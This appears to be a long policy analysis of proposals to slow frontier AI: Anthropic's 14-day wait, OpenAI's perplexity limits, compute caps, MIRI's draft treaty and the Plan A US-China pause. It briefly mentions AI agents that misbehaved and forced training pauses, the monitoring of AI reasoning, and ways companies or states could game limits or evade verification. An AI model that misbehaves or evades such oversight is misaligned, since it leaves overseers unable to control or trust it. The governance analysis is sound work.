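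The exemption for safety research is a weakness. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research, and has not said that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of how it used the model. Some work, such as finding errors in the software that trains models, serves both safety and capabilities research. It also matters when the 14 days begin, because a company saves many copies of a model during training, and a late copy might be almost as useful for research as the finished version.

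The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares this kind of limit to the 1963 nuclear test treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere but not underground, because other countries couldn't reliably detect those. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Only people with access to a company's computers could tell whether it was keeping to a waiting period.

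### OpenAI's proposal for a shared measure

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to agree on limits tied to a common score. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, he proposes using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability.

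Suppose the model gave the four tokens that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64. The perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83, so the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between 2.83 equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which would be about 1.04 here if it uses natural logarithms, as is usual. A lower score is better, and a score of 0 would mean that the model gave every correct token a probability of 1.

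GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results when OpenAI gave it open problems in mathematics. These scores mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 per cent, while the model that succeeded at mathematics gave it 47 per cent.

Pachocki argues that this measure has stayed useful since GPT-2, whereas ordinary tests become useless once models get nearly everything right. It also works the same way whether people or AI systems make the improvements. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that it is better than measuring computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

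Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Companies would promise not to go past a first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by finding a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. Altman and Brockman support this approach in their post. They ask for "evolving limits" that rise as safeguards improve, and say the test for passing the first limit should be whether people can monitor the model.

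### Where the first limit would fall

OpenAI's perplexity score proposal so far imposes no obligations on anyone. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki set no first limit and no date. Altman and Brockman did not add either, and neither text names a body to verify scores or a penalty for passing the limit.

The limit is a minimum score, because lower scores mean more capable models. Whether it ever binds will depend on the first minimum set. Suppose, using invented scores, that a leading company's best model scores 0.74 and would reach 0.69 in a year, while a rival's would go from 0.80 to 0.73.

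| Minimum score | Leading company | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | Slack of 0.04 | Slack of 0.08 |
| 0.71 | Depth of 0.02 | Slack of 0.02 |
| 0.75 | Depth of 0.06, and already past the limit | Depth of 0.02 |

At 0.65, both companies could sign and change nothing. At 0.71, the leader could continue as planned for about seven months, then would have to stop while the rival narrowed the gap, leaving a year-end lead of 0.02 instead of 0.04. The leader might accept that if it were worried enough about its own models, but it would have an obvious reason to argue for a lower number. At 0.75, the leader would have to stop immediately, so it would probably refuse to sign.

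A limit of 0.70 would require companies to improve their monitoring before they entered the range that Pachocki considers likely to bring new abilities, while a limit of 0.68 would not require it until they had already gone through that range.

A difference of a few hundredths determines which companies are constrained, but scores from different companies may not be comparable to that precision. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, which it is unlikely to give to its competitors. Pachocki acknowledges that companies train on different data and test on different text, and Microsoft's AI chief made the same objection, according to PYMNTS. A shared limit would probably need a neutral body with a secret test text and access to each company's models before they are tuned for use in products.

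Companies might also need legal permission to agree on a limit, because competitors that jointly restrict what they make can break antitrust law. The New Indian Express reports that Amodei, in a September essay, asked for a waiver that would let companies in democratic countries set such limits together.

### What perplexity leaves out

Pachocki concedes that the score doesn't capture progress made after pretraining, including the step-by-step reasoning that has made models much more capable. In thezvi's reading of OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Companies that had agreed in 2023 not to exceed GPT-4's score could still have made most of the progress OpenAI made up to late 2025.

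In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

The second objection is stronger for a limit than for an ordinary test. Under a limit, companies would want a good model to score badly, which is much easier than getting the good scores they normally want. A company could leave most computer code out of pretraining, score badly on a test made of code, and teach the model to program afterwards.

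As for the third objection, limits often shift competition to whatever they leave free. SALT I limited missile launchers but not warheads, and the competition moved to warheads. A limit that sent more money and talent into reinforcement learning could be worse than no limit, because it might make models harder to control. Reinforcement learning was the part of training that both companies suspended in the summer after their agents misbehaved.

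OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. This would partly address the problem of companies using reinforcement learning to escape a limit based on perplexity alone, because the limit could also cover performance on difficult tasks. But a limit with several measures would be harder to negotiate, since the companies would have to agree on a number for each one.

The proposal has already prompted two useful disclosures. OpenAI published figures that help its competitors see where it stands, and Anthropic published its own twelve days later. This resembles the small exchanges that Schelling thought could build trust, and both companies took the risk of disclosing without knowing whether a limit would follow.

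### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei wants the government to set the limits. In June, he called for a law under which officials could block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory safety tests (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). The November essay extends this proposal to models that a company trains and uses internally, which would cover incidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

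Mynavi News gives the fullest account of the proposal, which would apply only to companies with models at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model, before using it internally and before releasing it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents. A government agency or licensed outside body would test and audit the models, and independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees. Officials could stop the training, internal use or release of a model if it posed unacceptable risks, or if its safeguards did not match its abilities.

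The proposed law would also require a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend it. If the new model doubled the speed of research, each wait would delay progress by 30 to 45 days, compared with seven days under Anthropic's trial.

Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* describes the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the longer figure of 60 to 90 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. The gap doesn't mean that the longer proposal is insincere, because a company that waits alone loses ground to everyone, but if its American rivals wait too, it loses ground only to developers abroad. Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time. But if it stays at 14 days, Congress will have no evidence from Anthropic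 about how a 60-day wait affects a company.

The legally required wait would start only after a large increase in capability, so a developer could try to avoid it by spreading one large advance across several models, each below the threshold. To prevent this, the regulator would need to compare each new model with the last one that had completed a wait, not just with the previous model.

Requiring tests would add less than it seems to because, as thezvi points out, the major companies already test their models before release and use outside testers. Much depends on whether a bad result has consequences. The power to block a model and the waiting period are the parts most likely to change what companies do.

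There is no bill for the speed limit yet. Tech Trenches notes that the essay gives no text, sponsor or committee for it, and compares the proposal with a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers in October. Under that draft, the Commerce Department would have needed a federal judge's order to halt a model, and could have sought one only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state laws. Amodei now says that federal rules should be a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Either Anthropic changed its position within six weeks, or it was asking lawmakers in private for less than it asks for in public.

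### Good faith and the case for law

Under Watson's model, Anthropic's delay is better evidence of good faith than OpenAI's pauses, because no incident forced it. Moving more than 100 people to safety work may be even stronger evidence. It is hard to fake, since the employees know what they work on and many will eventually work elsewhere. It also slows other research for as long as they stay on safety work.

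Some of the work, though, would also have made sense for a purely commercial company. The weights of an unreleased model are among Anthropic's most valuable property, and their theft would hurt its shareholders. The effort spent on alignment is harder to explain commercially, although badly behaved agents are also bad for business.

Tech Trenches is suspicious of the timing. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. Its prospectus had described the delay as a risk, but an essay eleven days later presented it as a safety measure. Heath (2026) had suggested in August that investors would react strongly if a listed company paused as OpenAI had. Anthropic's shares rose by about 10 per cent on the day of the essay. The rise is weak evidence of what the delay costs, because investors had been able to read about the delay for five weeks and index funds had to buy the shares that day.

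Some critics think voluntary steps and moderate proposals take the place of stronger rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, as saying "blog posts are nice" but laws are better. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually end up controlling the rules meant for them. Testing and a 90-day wait burden a newcomer more than a large company.

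Amodei's statements make it hard to present Anthropic's restraint as a substitute for law. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his argument that the public is at risk if even one company abandons its voluntary commitments. In the essay, he also warns against trusting large technology companies to regulate themselves. Opponents of regulation could still cite the pauses as proof that companies slow down when they need to.

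Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions on the bills in Congress will be better evidence of their intentions than another essay, because a company that helped pass the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act would be accepting limits it could not later withdraw on its own.

Another delay by Anthropic in January would also be informative, since the holidays will be over and it would put more of the company's lead at risk. A start on schedule would be harder to interpret, because Anthropic alone decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

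## Compute caps and the six-stage route to a halt

OpenAI's proposed limit depends on a score, and companies would first have to agree on how to measure it. Most treaty proposals would instead limit the computing power used to train a model. Inspectors can count the chips that supply this power, much as satellites could photograph the launchers that SALT I limited. A compute cap bans training runs that use more than a stated number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP.

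### When a cap starts to bind

Suppose the largest training run in the world uses F operations, and that this figure grows by a factor of g each year. After t years, the largest run will use F × g^t. It reaches a cap of size C when

t = ln(C/F) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Until then the cap has slack, and everyone can comply without changing their plans.

*Trends in AI* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, puts g at 5 for leading language models since 2020. F is harder to estimate because companies rarely publish it. The largest run for which Epoch AI gives a figure is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a rough guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. If the largest run has grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, it is now about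 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

| Largest run today (F) | Cap of 10^27 | Cap of 10^28 | Cap of 10^29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 | Binds in 5 months | 22 months | 40 months |
| 1.3 × 10^27 | Binds already | 15 months | 32 months |
| 5 × 10^27 | Binds already | 5 months | 22 months |

A government could therefore announce a cap of 10^29 today and require nothing of any company for about two or three years. It could also expect a cap of 10^28 to bind within months and be wrong by more than a year, because nobody has told it the size of the largest run.

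Growth may also slow. According to Epoch AI, leading developers have made their training runs about 1.4 times as long each year, but a run longer than about nine months doesn't make economic sense, and developers may reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, g would fall to about 3.6. Starting from 1.3 × 10^27, a cap of 10^28 would then bind after 19 months instead of 15.

A cap on single training runs also leaves a lot of computing unrestricted. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, while the company's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion a year. Much of that money pays for experiments, which a cap on the final run would not limit.

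### The same cap admits better models every year

A fixed compute cap permits more capable models over time, because developers keep finding better algorithms and training data that let them reach a given level of ability with less computation. If the computation needed falls by a factor of s each year, then after t years a model trained at a cap of C will be as capable as one that would have needed C × s^t at the start.

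Estimates of s vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent chance that s is between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to superintelligence development, uses 3 in its draft treaty, but its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60 by a different method.

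Two of the draft treaties below set their cap at 10^24 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. The time until a run of that size could produce a model as capable as Grok 4 is ln(500)/ln(s) years:

| Yearly fall in computation needed (s) | Years after July 2025 | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 9.0 | Mid-2034 |
| 3 times | 5.7 | Early 2031 |
| 10 times | 2.7 | Spring 2028 |
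| 60 times | 1.5 | Early 2027 |

The higher figures probably overstate what would happen under a cap. Epoch AI discusses evidence that some of the biggest improvements help more as training runs get larger. In one set of experiments, switching from an older design to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 in small runs and 26 in runs thirty times the size. If developers could no longer increase the size of their runs, they would gain less from such improvements. Much of the remaining progress seems to come from better data, including text written by larger models, and developers could keep producing such text with models trained before the cap.

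To stay equally strict, a cap would have to fall by a factor of s each year. Governments could write an automatic reduction into the treaty, as the EU did for its carbon market, though they would have to choose a rate without knowing s. Neither draft with a 10^24 cap includes an automatic reduction. One has an annual conference to review the cap. The other lets a technical body lower it in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it. If the two countries can't agree, the cap stays at the same number and becomes less strict over time.

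### Thresholds that only trigger duties

EU and Californian law also set compute thresholds that trigger safety duties. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and imposes extra duties on its developer. The duties in California's SB 53 begin at 10^26 FLOP. Neither law caps compute, so a developer that meets these duties can train a model with a thousand times more compute than either threshold.

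As training runs get larger, a cap that required nothing at first comes to require a great deal, while a reporting threshold covers more models without requiring more of each. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty cites an estimate of about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by 2025, and Epoch AI projects more than 200 above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. Regulators with reports on 200 models to read will have good reason to raise the threshold. Meanwhile, better algorithms will let some developers build dangerous models without reaching it.

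A reporting threshold can still help prepare for a cap, because it makes companies count their operations and gives officials practice in checking the count. Deciding what to count is difficult. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report disagreement about whether to include training done after the first, largest phase. The number format matters too, since one draft treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. A developer could argue that most of a modern run, which uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, doesn't count. It would be much better to discover such a gap under a reporting rule than under a ban.

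### Three draft treaties and their first day

The three drafts below have similar aims but would require very different things of a member government on the day they took effect.

| Draft | Forbidden on the first day | Left for later |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-cap treaty (2023) | Building, possessing or using any AI system above 10^24 FLOP | An international agency and the rules for inspections |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2025) | Developing models above a compute threshold without oversight | Any pause, which depends on a finding of unacceptable risk |
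| MIRI's agreement (2025) | Training above 10^24 FLOP, further training of older models above 10^23, and some research | Finding the smaller chip clusters, and deciding when to lift the ban |

The compute-cap treaty has the strictest written terms. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), drafted with Akash Wasil, would prohibit developing, possessing or using systems above the cap of 10^24. By MIRI's count, between 50 and 100 models were above 10^24 by mid-2025, so members would have to switch off most of the chatbots people now use. Governments would also have to regulate everything between 10^21 and 10^24.

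The draft treaty puts the hardest duty first and leaves its enforcement to later talks. Governments would report their own large concentrations of chips, and would promise only to negotiate "in good faith" about an agency and outside inspectors. The treaty would also take effect 60 days after any two countries had ratified it, so two countries without a large data centre could bring it into force without changing anything.

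In another paper, *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) propose starting with national law. They want the United States and the United Kingdom to cap training immediately, and the first country to do so would then draft the treaty. This would give other governments a working example to copy and much better evidence of sincerity than a signature. It would also put the first country's companies at a disadvantage until other countries joined.

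Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Above a compute threshold, developers would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. A network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable, but the treaty would not ban any training run outright.

On the first day, this would add little for a company that already accepts outside testing, though the institutes' power to order a pause would be new. How often they used that power would depend on whether an unclear test result justified a pause. Scholefield and colleagues describe model testing as an immature science that can't certify a system as safe. They contrast Luca Righetti, who wants tests that would clearly convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, with Miotti and Wasil, who think developers should have to prove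 that it is safe. Anthropic's biology tests in early 2026 did not establish whether its models were dangerous or safe, so development would have continued under Righetti's approach and stopped under Miotti and Wasil's.

### MIRI's thresholds and the 16-chip rule

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the most detailed of the three drafts, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. Under their draft, the United States and China would jointly lead a coalition that other countries could join, and each of the two would have a veto.

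The draft would let anyone train a model using less than 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code and data for review and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Above 10^24, training would be illegal unless the coalition made an exception, for example for medical technology. People could keep using older models, including those above the limit, but could not add more than 10^23 FLOP of training to them.

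To enforce this, governments would have to put every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into a facility that the coalition monitors. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose the number by working out how long an illegal run would take on hidden chips:

| Size of cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When inspectors should have found it |
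|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 1 day | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |

The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At the speeds in the table, it could reach the banned level in about 11 minutes. Looking for the largest clusters first is therefore sensible. They are also the easiest to find, since they use as much electricity as a town.

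The appendix's timetable doesn't match the draft's legal text. The legal text gives governments 120 days to find and move every cluster above the limit, while the appendix allows two years for clusters of between 16 and 100 chips. The longer period is probably more realistic. Scher and colleagues admit that clusters below 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and that 16 is a challenging limit.

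They would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, so that better algorithms don't undermine these limits. They call this "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. If the computation needed for training fell by two-thirds each year, governments would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three, which would mean monitoring ordinary people's computers.

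### The six stages

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not ready to sign any of this, so an appendix to the draft describes how the United States and China might work up to it. They call this "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation", so it is unfair to treat it as MIRI's preferred plan. Still, it is one of the few proposals to set out, step by step, how small measures could lead to a ban.

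| Stage | Main steps | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joint declaration on responsible AI; promise not to be the first to attack power grids, hospitals and similar targets with AI; start of chip tracking and verification research | None |
| 2 | Secure lines between officials; yearly confidential disclosures about important AI systems; advance notice of large training runs | None |
| 3 | Negotiation of limits; joint tests of ways to verify what chips are doing | None |
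| 4 | The agreement takes effect | Runs above 10^24 FLOP banned |
| 5 | Research into how to build superintelligence safely | Ban continues |
| 6 | Superintelligence, once the world has solved the problems | Replaced by safeguards |

The stages have no dates and no conditions for moving from one to the next. Either government could stay at stage two for ten years without breaking a promise. MIRI suggests that a crisis, a near miss or strong public demand might produce the necessary political will. If so, the trigger is an event outside the plan, and the early stages matter mainly because they could help the two countries act quickly afterward.

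Some of the early steps would require very little. The promise about cyberattacks extends a 2024 understanding between the two countries about keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons. The promise would not constrain either country until a conflict in which one wanted to break it. The disclosures of stage two cover the purpose and abilities of important systems, the hardware they run on, and the location and capacity of data centres, but not the models. Intelligence agencies can probably already find any data centre with more than about 10,000 H100s, so naming those would reveal little. Describing the systems' abilities would reveal much more and be harder to check.

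### What has to start early

Chip tracking is the strongest candidate for a real first step. Under MIRI's timetable, inspectors have one day to start monitoring the largest clusters and ten days to start monitoring those with more than 1,000 chips. No government could meet these deadlines unless it already knew where the chips were, and Scher and colleagues assume that governments would know.

Many chips are in nobody's records. By one estimate, smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At MIRI's price of about $31,000 a chip, the difference would pay for about 100,000 H100s. Anyone who secretly assembled that many could complete a banned training run in an afternoon. Tracking chips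 would be useful even without a treaty. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, so at least one government has a reason to pay for tracking now.

Verification research is the other candidate. Inspectors would need to tell whether a chip is running an existing model, which the agreement would allow, or training a new one. Security features built into the chips could report this remotely. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers that features able to resist a government cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might be ready within months. Adding them to existing chips could take another one or two years. More money would probably help, but engineers would still have to design, manufacture and try to break several versions before a rival government trusted the result.

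A programme that began only at stage four would therefore leave the ban without these features for three to seven years. MIRI's answer is to post inspectors in the data centres and switch off any chips they can't verify. It describes the agreement as technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. If that is right, a cap is possible without the research, but the research would make it cheaper and less intrusive. That may decide whether governments accept a cap, since few would want a rival's inspectors in their data centres indefinitely.

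The research could also be an early obligation that changes what governments do. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on these features in the year before they wrote, so new spending would add to a low baseline. But stage one sets no budget or deadline, so a government could comply by relabelling a few existing chip security projects. A joint test in a working data centre in each country would be much harder to fake. That test comes at stage three, but nothing seems to prevent the two countries from trying it on a small scale at stage one.

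### The cost of three stages without a limit

Companies could train models of any size during the first three stages. MIRI's own arguments against waiting apply to this period. More countries would acquire chips, governments might build secret data centres, and someone might train a model dangerous enough that inspectors would have to control its use as well as the training of new models.

Suppose the three stages take three years. If the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year, a run of 4 × 10^22 FLOP would by then achieve what takes 10^24 at the start. If it falls by a factor of ten each year, 10^21 would be enough. A cluster of 16 H100s, which would be exempt from monitoring, could complete the first run in 27 days and the second in less than 18 hours. Governments would have to agree on limits much lower than those in the draft and much harder to enforce.

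MIRI's assumption that controlling training is enough may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues based it on their judgment in August 2025 that running existing models couldn't do much to bring superintelligence closer. In November 2026, METR concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress. The draft would also check its research ban partly by interviewing the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do such work, which would miss research done by AI systems. An agreement signed now would probably need rules about what existing models may be used for, and MIRI expects those to be more invasive.

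The exemption for older models makes the wait even more harmful. Once negotiators start discussing a ban at stage three, every developer has a reason to finish its largest run before stage four, because it could keep using the resulting model. The other country would see this happening through the advance notice from stage two, but it would have no right to object and might start a larger run itself.

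Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that an AI agreement should instead start with limits and decide later when to relax them. The Vienna Convention of 1985, the forerunner of the Montreal Protocol, committed governments to study the ozone layer and left the limits for later, but Finke thinks AI develops too quickly for that approach. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If governments couldn't agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

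This avoids the years of unlimited training and gives supporters of AI development a reason to help finish the later stage. But it requires two governments to accept a cap at the start, and MIRI's first three stages exist because they aren't willing to. The choice between the two orders probably depends on whether the early steps would change anyone's mind. If it will take a crisis to change minds anyway, the most useful early steps are those that shorten the time between the crisis and a working ban. Tracking and verification research would do this, but a declaration about responsible AI probably wouldn't.

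### Which early steps would be hard to reverse

Governments could abandon most of the first two stages in a day. They could stop answering the secure line, stop giving notice of training runs, or declare that the other side had broken its word.

Governments couldn't take back what they had disclosed. A country that gave its rival a list of its smaller data centres, with their capacity, would make them easier to watch and, in a war, easier to attack. The list would stay useful for a while, since a very large data centre takes about two years to build. An insincere government would hesitate to accept these risks, so an honest list would be good evidence of sincerity.

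A register of chips would lose its value faster. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If a government stopped updating its register and its chip purchases followed this trend, the register would cover at most about 40 per cent of the government's computing power after one year and 16 per cent after two.

Hardware changes would last longest. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each country permanently shut off the other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. A government that regretted installing these would have to replace its chips, which could cost many billions of dollars. For the same reason, neither country seems likely to agree to them early, and the draft doesn't require them.

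### Twelve months' notice

MIRI's draft would let a country withdraw if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, a condition common in arms control treaties. The country would have to give 12 months' notice. Miotti's draft requires six months' notice, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. Finke recommends four months, which is shorter than most notice periods in a set of 86 international agreements.

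The drafts differ because they guard against different dangers. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. The members would need to leave in time to stay ahead of it, and the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months. MIRI is more worried about the country that leaves. During the 12 months, that country would have to surrender its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, or let inspectors destroy them. If it tried to build superintelligence afterwards, the remaining members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

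A country that wanted to leave in order to build advanced AI would have little reason to follow these rules, because following them would leave it without the means to do so. It could instead keep its chips and start training, which is usually called a breakout. At the speeds MIRI assumes, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could repeat a run the size of Grok 4's in about two months, and Colossus 2 could do it in four days. Both are much shorter than the 12-month notice period, which would protect the other countries only if they could seize or disable the chips soon after the departing country stopped cooperating.

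North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a discouraging precedent. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, reversed it before the notice period ended, and left in 2003. Many members don't recognise the 2003 withdrawal, and the UN imposed sanctions after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, but the country kept its weapons. Sanctions on the United States or China would be harder to organise, and a military strike on either could start a nuclear war.

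Strict exit terms could also keep countries out. Finke argues that governments will expect their view of AI to change quickly, and that they are more likely to cheat if the agreement gives them no acceptable way to leave. Some governments may see a rule that departing countries must give up their chips as a reason never to join, or to hide a few thousand chips before joining.

The notice period would apply only from stage four. Before then, there would be no agreement to withdraw from, so either country could stop cooperating without warning. Shared control over the chips would make a sudden exit much harder at any stage, but it depends on the same chip-security research that MIRI expects to take years.

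## Plan A: a US-China pause set for 2035

MIRI's outline would let companies train models of any size during its first three stages. Plan A, a newer proposal for a US-China agreement, would begin to limit them within about a year of signing. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to build superintelligence ends badly. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the proposal on 9 July 2026.

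The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In its scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, told Lawfare that the scenario assumes the US government follows the plan's recommendations. Other governments act in their own interests, and cheat if they would benefit. Plan A is therefore little help in judging whether American leaders would want such a deal, but it is detailed enough for readers to assess whether the deal would hold if they did.

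### What each stage forbids

Under Plan A, as Gan (2026) summarises it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

| Period | What happens | What is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | The United States acts alone, and companies let outsiders see how they train models | Ideally, a wide gap between the models a company uses itself and those it sells |
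| 2029 to 2030 | Both countries declare their chips and install monitoring equipment | New training runs, until the monitoring works |
| From 2030 | Chips move to sites that both countries audit, and companies publish their algorithms | Training anywhere else, and any method the governments agree to ban |
| Early 2030s to 2035 | Both countries raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate | Models above the ceiling |
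| 2035 to 2040 | AI systems as able as top human experts work on safety and other problems | More capable models |
| From 2040 | Development resumes | Whatever the governments and their AI advisers still think unsafe |

The deal centres on audited sites. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the two governments would bring AI chips into them. Few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so the governments can control new chips by telling those companies whom to supply. Inspectors would find older chips through electricity use and sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that they would find 98.5 per cent. By the plan's figures, the world will have computing power equal to about 200 million H100s by the start of 2029. The missing 1.5 per cent would equal about 3 million H100s, twice the computing power of today's largest known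 data centre.

Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to develop. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, also concludes that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. If development began only when the governments signed in 2029, it might not finish until 2031, and the training ban would have to last until then.

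Few AI proposals require so much so early. Companies could keep their model weights secret but not their algorithms, and they could no longer train wherever they liked. The plan is also designed so that most progress comes from larger computers instead of better algorithms. With enough computing power, developers can use safer but less efficient designs, such as models that reason in readable text.

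The dates for the pause and the restart are only guesses, because both depend on conditions being met. The pause begins when the ceiling reaches the level of top human experts, and it ends when governments are very confident that they can make AI systems share human aims.

Alexander gives several reasons not to pause for much longer. Arms control treaties tend to collapse, someone might use the missing chips to build a dangerous model, and better technology will eventually let small groups do what only large data centres can do now.

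### The threat to destroy data centres

To enforce its terms, the plan relies on what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each country would build its new data centres where it could not easily defend them from the other, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival country kept sending them encrypted permission to continue.

If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own data centres as it withdrew, so that the other could not seize them. Each would keep a reserve of chips elsewhere, in roughly the proportions that existed before the deal. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the team, argues that this makes war less likely than putting the data centres at home, because neither side would have much reason to fight over data centres it could not hope to keep.

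Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives reasons to doubt each step of this threat. A country might not detect a breach for days, and by then the cheating country might have copied its new model to a safe place. It might also have disabled the shutdown switches or sent troops to defend its data centres.

Forethought is most concerned that the injured country wouldn't carry out its threat to punish a breach. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects retaliation. Here, the fear of retaliation discourages the punishment, because a country that punishes a breach expects to lose its own data centres in return. China would have an extra reason to hesitate, since in the plan's 2040 figures it has more than half as much computing power as the United States but a reserve only a tenth the size.

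The country carrying out the threat would also lose more every year. Rodriguez and Cox note that the economy would still roughly double each year under Plan A. Much of that growth would come from robots and chip factories in special zones. The injured country would have to destroy these as well, or the cheat could quickly rebuild. A president who might have accepted losing some data centres in 2031 would be giving up most of the country's industry by 2039.

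Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of both countries' economies. Each government would also have to trust these systems with a decision it had refused to leave to its rival.

### Who decides what to ban

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Plan A is incomplete as a deal. According to the essay, the plan explains in detail how the countries would inspect each other and how each could cripple the other, but gives no procedure for settling disagreements by less drastic means.

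The essay uses an example from the plan in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let a model pick up new abilities while people use it. Safety tests depend on studying a model before release, so they could become useless if the model kept learning afterwards. American regulators want a ban, but Chinese regulators don't. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they "bargain and threaten", and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. Under the plan, countries would generally ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, with each country's view "weighted by bargaining clout".

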